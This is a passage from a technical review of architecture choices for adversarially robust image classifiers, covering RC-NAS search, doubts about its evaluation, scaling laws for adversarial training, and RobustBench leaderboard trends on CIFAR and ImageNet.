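Some rankings reversed with size. With 24 starting channels, a wiring chosen in the supernet of that width scored 0.594, and a wiring chosen for a target of 1.0 billion FLOPs scored 0.572. With 64 starting channels, the first wiring scored 0.636 and the second 0.648. The first used about 25% more FLOPs at both widths, which may explain its lead at 24 channels but not its loss at 64. Ning and colleagues also plot two wirings whose curves cross at equal FLOPs.

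Targeting a size had little practical benefit, however. The wiring chosen for 1.0 billion FLOPs also had a higher estimated score at 0.78 billion (0.649) than the wiring chosen for that size (0.645). After full training and under 20-step PGD, the targeted networks beat those from an ordinary search by 0.3 points at 0.78 billion FLOPs and 0.6 points at 1.0 billion. The standard deviation across four seeds was 0.3 to 0.4 points.

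Changing the dataset had a larger effect. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the network designed for 0.5 billion FLOPs reached 61.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the one designed for 0.78 billion reached 57.0%. The smaller network also led on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64-pixel images in 200 classes, but by only 0.6 points. Ning and colleagues suggest that a design found on CIFAR-10 may not be the best for other datasets. *On Adversarial Robustness* found a similar dependence in networks without adversarial training. Searched designs were more robust than hand-made ones on small datasets and simple tasks, but less robust on larger datasets or harder tasks.

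These results give some reason to doubt that a ratio fitted with one block on CIFAR-10 is best for every block and dataset. They do not test the 7:3 ratio directly, because every network had eight cells and only the width changed to fill the budget.

Ning and colleagues also tested whether one-step training can replace multi-step training, a shortcut that matters for the ImageNet rule. They trained one supernet with one-step FGSM and another with seven-step PGD, then ranked the same 200 wirings in each. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.085. Peng and colleagues ranked three ImageNet networks correctly with one-step training, but they used random starting points and trained each network separately. The problem may therefore be specific to supernets or to FGSM without random starting points.

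### A search over every stage

RC-NAS, the method in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, comes closer to testing RobustScaling because it adjusts depth and width separately in each stage. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which choices earn a high reward. The agent starts from a standard wide network, called the teacher, and shrinks it.

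The agent's input, or state, has three parts:

- The teacher's shape: the depth, width, downsampling and block type of each stage.
- The teacher's cost in FLOPs.
- A measure of how strongly the attack affects the teacher on the given dataset. This is the change in the teacher's output divided by the size of the perturbation.

Its action sets four things for each stage: the fraction of blocks to keep, the fraction of channels to keep, whether the stage halves the feature map, and whether it uses RobustResBlock. The program then builds the network, trains it adversarially for five epochs and measures its robust accuracy on 256 held-out images. If the network is within the FLOP budget, the reward is

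$$R=C(2-C)\cdot\frac{A_{\text{student}}}{A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where $A$ is robust accuracy and $C$ appears to be the fraction of the teacher removed, since the formula is meant to encourage compression and peaks at $C=1$. A network over budget gets $\epsilon(R+1)-1$ instead, and $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0 during training. Exceeding the budget therefore costs nothing at first but eventually earns a reward of −1.

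This reward can rank a smaller network above a more robust one, even when both are within the budget. A student half the teacher's size and 10% more robust, in relative terms, earns 0.83, while one a quarter of the teacher's size and 5% less robust earns 0.89.

The agent first trains on a mixture of datasets, attacks and teachers. This takes about 45 hours and covers 500 candidate networks. The agent then adapts to the target task in ten iterations, which take 3 to 10 hours. The final networks get full adversarial training with TRADES.

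The table compares them with the RobustResNets under AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NAS from WRN-28-10 | 18.8M | 4.98G | 57.66% | 29.35% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.11G | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| RC-NAS from WRN-34-12 | 37.4M | 9.67G | 58.68% | 30.79% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0M | 10.8G | 55.49% | 27.68% |
| RC-NAS from WRN-46-14 | 68.5M | 18.4G | 59.21% | 31.75% |
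| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9M | 19.9G | 55.84% | 28.48% |
| RC-NAS from WRN-70-16 | 129M | 35.8G | 59.98% | 32.02% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 39.4G | 56.29% | 29.00% |

The searched networks lead by 3.2 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.6 to 3.3 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, the comparison covers only the two larger budgets, where the searched networks reach 28.55% against 25.84% for RobustResNet-A3, and 29.64% against 27.45% for RobustResNet-A4.

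The searched networks achieve these leads with 1 to 10% fewer FLOPs and 1 to 12% fewer parameters than the RobustResNets, so a larger budget doesn't explain the leads. Seed noise doesn't explain them either, because the reported standard deviations are at most about 0.3 points.

### Doubts about the attacks

The testing method is a more serious problem. Wang, Sapkota and colleagues describe making the test images by attacking the teacher and then giving those images to the searched network. Attacks usually work less well on a network they did not target. Ning and colleagues' network at 1.0 billion FLOPs kept 53.2% accuracy under a direct 100-step PGD attack, compared with 61.6% on images made to fool a separately trained copy of itself and 64.1% on images made to fool a ResNet-18.

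The CIFAR scores listed for the RobustResNets are the same as those reported by Huang, Lu and colleagues, who attacked each network directly. If the searched networks were tested only on adversarial images generated against their teachers, this difference in testing could easily account for a three-point lead.

Two other results suggest that the tests were not ordinary direct attacks:

- **Larger perturbations barely mattered.** The smallest searched network scored 61.05% under PGD at a limit of 4/255 and 60.15% at 16/255. In the depth-width trial of *RobArch*, doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 cut every network's accuracy by more than half. RobustResNet-A2's listed accuracy even rises from 59.72% at 8/255 to 60.78% at 12/255, although the larger limit allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial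 Robustness*, start from the more usual expectation that a network tuned to one small limit may do poorly at larger ones.
- **AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet.** The searched network at 18.4 billion FLOPs scored 28.55% under AutoAttack but 22.79% under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack, the stricter test, should normally give the lower score, as it does for WRN-46-14 in the same table (16.28% against 20.52%).

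These anomalies make the size of the lead unreliable until somebody attacks the searched networks and the RobustResNets directly with the same code, but they do not show that the searched networks are worse.

The lead also depends on the agent's practice phase. Without it, the agent trained only on the target task and did no better than the fixed design. Its network at 5 billion FLOPs scored 54.12% on CIFAR-10 and 26.14% on CIFAR-100, slightly below RobustResNet-A1. On Tiny-ImageNet, its networks reached 25.94% and 27.13%, about level with RobustResNet-A3 and A4.

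### More than depth and width changed

Even if the gains are real, they may not come from a better split between depth and width. The agent can keep or remove blocks but cannot add any, and its four teachers have 12, 15, 21 and 33 blocks. The RobustResNets at the same budgets have 35, 42, 55 and 68. RC-NAS therefore could not have found the deep, narrow shapes that RobustScaling recommends, even if they were best.

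The published sizes also imply that the agent changed where the networks downsample. The network made from WRN-28-10 has 96% of its teacher's FLOPs but only 52% of its parameters. Removing blocks and channels could not cut so many parameters while saving so few FLOPs. If all the saved FLOPs came from the last stage, where parameters are most concentrated, the network would still have about 33 million parameters instead of 18.8 million. Switching to RobustResBlock would change neither count much.

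Delaying a downsampling step would explain how a network with fewer parameters can use as much compute as its teacher, because blocks then work on larger feature maps. Neither RobustScaling nor the width-depth ratio covers this choice, but on ImageNet, Peng and colleagues gained 2.49 points by postponing downsampling in ResNet-50, nearly as much as RC-NAS's lead.

The choice of block also differs, since RobustResNets use RobustResBlock in every stage, while the agent can mix it with ordinary blocks. Training may differ too, because Wang, Sapkota and colleagues say their TRADES training used AutoAttack, whereas Huang, Lu and colleagues used ten-step PGD.

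### How the chosen shapes vary

RobustScaling's 2:2:1 and 2:2.5:1 splits and its depth share are fixed, but Wang, Sapkota and colleagues report that their agent's choices changed with the task in three ways:

- **Attack:** under AutoAttack, the agent kept more of the first two stages and cut the last one more than it did for milder attacks.
- **Budget:** the network at 5 billion FLOPs had much more width relative to its depth than the one at 10 billion. The two teachers have almost the same proportions, so this difference came from the agent.
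- **Dataset:** at 5 billion FLOPs, the agent kept a relatively wide last stage, especially on CIFAR-100.

The first pattern fits RobustScaling's small last stage. The second conflicts with RobustScaling's constant depth share and looks more like EfficientNet's faster growth in depth. Wang, Sapkota and colleagues suggest that a small network needs width to learn enough features for classification, while a larger one can give up width for robustness. The third pattern is also plausible, since distinguishing 100 classes may need more channels near the output, and Huang, Lu and colleagues fitted their stage splits only on CIFAR-10.

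Information about the attack seemed to help the agent. On Tiny-ImageNet at the 20-billion budget, removing this information from the agent's input lowered the final network's AutoAttack score from 28.55% to 23.85%, below that of RobustResNet-A3. If the scores are reliable, this is the best evidence that no single shape suits every task.

But the rewards behind these choices were very noisy. With 256 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3 points, as large as the lead over the RobustResNets. Five epochs of training could also bias the agent towards width, as Bello and colleagues' results for short runs suggest. The fixed-FLOP sweeps, with 100 epochs per network, are better evidence about the depth share than the agent's choices at two budgets.

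A fairer search would fix the block and the downsampling, allow at least as many blocks as RobustScaling uses, and let the program choose only depth and width. It would still cover only one family of networks. *NERO-Net* (2026), which designs robust networks by evolutionary search, criticises earlier architecture studies for concentrating on residual networks and for relying on adversarial training, which makes the architecture's contribution hard to isolate. The first criticism applies to both RobustScaling and RC-NAS. The second matters less for a scaling rule meant for adversarial training, because its users need to know how a shape performs after that training.

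## Scaling laws and practice with much larger training sets

The shape rules and searches described so far all came from comparing networks on a fixed training set. A team with more compute can also train on more images, because diffusion models can generate millions of them. A scaling law estimates how best to divide a training budget between network size and data. The main scaling law for adversarial training does not include network shape, and the network that set the CIFAR-10 record in 2024 with the help of this law was an ordinary wide residual network.

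### Eight networks and up to 100 million images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, and each network saw nearly every image only once. Training on 100 million images is equivalent in length to 2,000 passes over the real CIFAR-10 training set. Training used TRADES with ten attack steps, and evaluation used 40-step PGD on the CW loss. Accuracy under this PGD attack is usually about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

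They also varied image quality by using seven settings of three image generators. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best.

For a network with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ images, the training compute was

$$C \approx 7822\,N D$$

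One adversarial update takes about as much compute as 27 forward passes. Finding the perturbation takes 21 of these, two for each attack step and one for the clean image, and updating the weights takes the other six. An ordinary update takes three, so adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute. This is a little less than the factor of eleven from counting attack steps, because an attack step needs gradients only for the image, not the weights.

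Dividing 7822 by 27 gives 290 operations per parameter in a forward pass. Standard wide networks perform about 145 multiply-adds per parameter, so Bartoldson and colleagues evidently count each multiply-add as two operations. The constant 7822 also depends on the network's shape. It would be about 14,700 for RobustScaling's networks, which do almost twice as much arithmetic per parameter. Applying the law to WRN-A4 without changing the constant would underestimate its training compute by nearly half.

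### The fitted law

The main fit has three terms:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. $E'$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The fitted constants are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.23$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $\epsilon=0.16$. Worse training images therefore increase $E'$ and reduce the benefit of adding more.

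At a fixed budget, a network that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer images. The best split is where this exchange no longer changes the loss, which happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}=\beta B'/D^{\beta}$. Combining this condition with the formula for compute gives

$$N^*\propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal, the best network size and the best dataset size both grow roughly as the square root of compute.

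Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with two other fits. The envelope fit uses no formula for the loss. It finds the lowest loss that any network reached at each level of compute, and then fits power laws to the sizes of those networks and their datasets. The bottleneck fit lets poor images limit the benefit of extra data:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\Big(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta}+E'$$

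Adding images hardly helps once $B/D$ is small compared with the quality term. With the published constants, the two terms are equal at roughly a billion images for the best generator and only a few hundred thousand for the worst.

The table gives the exponents from each fit and what they imply for a tenfold rise in compute.

| Fit | Images | Exponent, parameters | Exponent, images | Parameters, 10× compute | Images, 10× compute |
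|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | FID 35.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 | ×5.4 | ×1.9 |
| Envelope | FID 1.76 | 0.56 | 0.43 | ×3.6 | ×2.7 |
| Three-term | any FID | 0.48 | 0.52 | ×3.0 | ×3.3 |
| Bottleneck | FID 0 (hypothetical) | 0.47 | 0.53 | ×3.0 | ×3.4 |

The fits consistently indicate that parameters and data should grow at similar rates when the images are good, but most of the extra compute should go into a larger network when the images are the worst.

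The main fit excludes networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that were trained on more than 10 million good images, because these networks did worse than the formula predicted. This excluded 12 of the 40 runs behind the main constants. Putting them back changed $\alpha$ only from 0.24 to 0.25 and left $\beta$ at 0.23, so the advice on how to split compute does not depend on the exclusion.

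### A tenfold rise in compute

Before 2024, the most robust standard network was a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters. It trained on 100 million images, counting repeats, which by the formula above took about $2.1\times10^{20}$ operations. Using the rounded constants and the best images, the three-term law recommends a smaller network at this budget, with about 93 million parameters and 290 million images. The predicted loss is 0.728. To convert loss to accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

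$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

This gives 71.2%.

With ten times the compute, the best network has about 290 million parameters and trains on 930 million images, both a little more than three times as many as before. The loss falls to 0.689 and the accuracy rises by 3.0 points to 74.1%. Doubling the starting compute would add about one point. A second tenfold increase would add only 2.3 points.

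The same line predicts a maximum accuracy of about 84% for the best images and 90% for perfect ones. Some of the remaining 10% error may be impossible to remove. Three members of the research team looked at the images that had fooled their best network, and their answers suggest that people would also score about 90% on the attacked test set. Some of these images no longer showed the original object clearly, and others seemed to show a different one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, and conclude that the field needs better architectures and training algorithms.

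### The shapes behind the law

Even so, they did not test a robust architecture. They knew that the modified WRN-70-16 from *Robust Principles* was slightly more robust than the standard one, but kept standard networks because these are widely used for the problem. They list the depths and widths but don't explain how they chose them. The depth shares below follow from the network names.

| Network | Parameters | Depth share |
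|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 6M | 0.50 |
| WRN-40-4 | 9M | 0.60 |
| WRN-82-4 | 20M | 0.76 |
| WRN-28-12 | 53M | 0.25 |
| WRN-58-12 | 122M | 0.43 |
| WRN-82-12 | 178M | 0.52 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 0.41 |
| WRN-82-16 | 316M | 0.45 |

The depth share varies widely and follows no growth rule. Each size also has only one shape, so the data cannot show whether a deeper, narrower network with the same number of parameters would have had a lower loss.

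This complicates the best evidence for the law. At the training budget of the earlier WRN-70-16, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, on more images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than WRN-70-16, with less than a third of the parameters and FLOPs per forward pass. They attribute the gain to a better balance between network size and data, but two other things changed as well:

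- **Images:** WRN-82-8 trained on 300 million different images, some from better generators, while WRN-70-16 had 50 million. By the three-term law, changing only the balance would have gained about 0.4 points.
- **Shape:** WRN-82-8 has a depth share of 0.62, much closer to RobustScaling's 0.7 than WRN-70-16 is.

Training WRN-34-13 on the same images would separate the effect of shape from that of size, because it would have about 78 million parameters but a depth share of only 0.28.

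Bartoldson and colleagues passed the old record with 20% less training compute and 70% less compute per prediction. They estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, which makes smaller networks a good choice for frequent use. Their record network, WRN-94-16, has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images, using about seven times the training compute of the earlier WRN-70-16.

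### Compared with the gain from reshaping

RobustScaling alone adds an estimated 1.5 points under the CW attack at 5 billion FLOPs and 1.8 points at 40 billion. Under the three-term law, a gain of that size would require three to four times the example's training compute. On these figures, reshaping a network appears to be a low-compute alternative to scaling it up.

The comparison is only rough, though both gains are against similar attacks. Huang, Lu and colleagues measured the effect of network shape by training each network for 100 passes over 50,000 real images, so part of the gain may come from reduced overfitting. In the scaling-law runs, images were rarely repeated. With 50 million generated images, the modified WRN-70-16 beat the standard one by less than the roughly 0.7 points that the law would predict from its extra compute alone.

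The two gains also refer to different compute budgets. Reshaping the network keeps the FLOPs of a forward pass fixed, while the scaling law describes an increase in total training compute, split between a larger network and more data.

It is also unclear which part of the law a better shape would change. If it changed only the size term, which is about 0.064 for WRN-70-16, a perfect shape could gain at most 4.8 points for that network, and the limit would fall as networks grew. A shape that lowered the floor $E'$ would help at every size. Refitting the law with RobustScaling's networks would distinguish these cases, and the smaller sizes might be enough.

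### Why wide residual networks became the default

The preference for standard shapes predates the scaling law. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to study losses, extra data, activation functions and size. They used wide residual networks "for consistency with prior work", with up to 70 layers and widening factors up to 20. They found that larger networks were more robust, and their largest, WRN-70-16, became a standard choice for record attempts.

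Gowal and colleagues' results give little evidence on whether depth or width is the better use of compute. Without extra data, RobustBench lists their WRN-70-16 at 57.20% and their WRN-34-20 at 56.86%. The deeper network is ahead by 0.34 points but needs about 46% more FLOPs. The gap is also close to noise, since ten runs of WRN-28-10 in the same study had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. With extra images, WRN-70-16 reached 65.88%, which is 3.1 points above WRN-28-10's 62.80%, but it needed about 7.5 times the FLOPs.

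### CIFAR leaderboards and recent papers

As of April 2026, WRN-94-16 still led the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench, which ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced.

| Rank | Network | AutoAttack | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | Uniform |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 71.59% | Uniform |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | *Robust Principles* |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | Uniform |
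| 14 | WideResNet-A4 | 65.79% | RobustScaling, judging by its name |
| 24 | WRN-34-R | 62.54% | Narrow last stage |

The second-ranked entry is WRN-94-16 with an added operator called MeanSparse. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the operator. A standard WRN-70-16 ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, at 42.67%.

Of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, 43 use WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10, and five use networks with a robust shape. Most of the entries are older than RobustScaling, so it is fairer to count only the 14 from 2023 and 2024. Five of those use WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10, and two use versions of the same robust-shaped network from *Robust Principles*.

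The leaderboard is also out of date, with no entries from after 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 1.3 points above WRN-94-16. Its network, ViT-L/2, is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. ViT-L/2 has 302 million parameters and trained on as many images as WRN-94-16, counting repeats, but only 50 million of the generated images were distinct. Scaling up from the FLOPs listed for a smaller version gives an estimate of about 77 billion per forward pass, compared with roughly 54 billion for WRN-94-16, so extra compute may explain part of its lead.

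The result for the smaller version, ViT-B/2, is stronger evidence. With the same generated images and number of training passes as WRN-70-16, it reached 71.31% against 70.69%, using 21.9 billion FLOPs instead of 38.8 billion. But it depends heavily on generated data. When Wu, Song and colleagues trained it for half as long on real images alone, it scored 56.85% under 40-step PGD, compared with 73.77% when nine-tenths of the images were generated. The best type of architecture, as well as the best size, may therefore change with the amount of data.

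Wu, Song and colleagues describe wide residual networks as the benchmark models for robust accuracy. They also argue that further changes to these networks are unlikely to bring substantial gains, because *Robust Principles* added only 0.4 points to the record. That gain comes from one network trained with one recipe and plentiful data.

The older defaults were still in use in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small module that rescales a network's activations. They added it to ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 and trained for 100 epochs, with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule that Huang, Lu and colleagues had used for RobustScaling. They kept their training settings consistent with earlier work "to ensure a fair comparison". On ResNet-18 they compared the module with seven earlier defences.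 Switching to a RobustResNet would have meant retraining all seven, which is a good reason to keep a familiar network even if a better one exists.

Papers on architecture use the RobustResNets as baselines, but there is little sign that researchers working on losses, data or add-on defences have adopted them. This is weak evidence about the scaling rule, because those researchers usually want to change one thing at a time.

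### ImageNet

On ImageNet, newer architectures have largely replaced residual networks among the most robust models. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Both normally begin with a single layer that divides the image into patches. Replacing this layer with several ordinary convolutions made the networks more robust, and the modified ConvNeXt was the most robust to $\ell_\infty$-bounded attacks. They also plotted their networks against earlier ones, including the three *RobArch* models, so the comparison covered residual networks with shapes chosen for robustness as well as standard ones.

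According to Wu, Song and colleagues, transformer-based networks led the ImageNet leaderboard by 2025. Later that year, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* by scaling up both the network and the number of generated images. The best network in *Robust Principles* reached 48.94% two years earlier, without generated images. Much of the difference probably comes from data and network size, so it does not measure the value of either architecture.

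The move to transformers limits where the shape rules apply. A standard vision transformer keeps the same width and resolution in every block, so it has no stages to divide depth and width between. A designer still has to choose the number and width of blocks, but RobustScaling's depth share and the width-depth ratio both come from convolutional networks and give no tested value for that choice.
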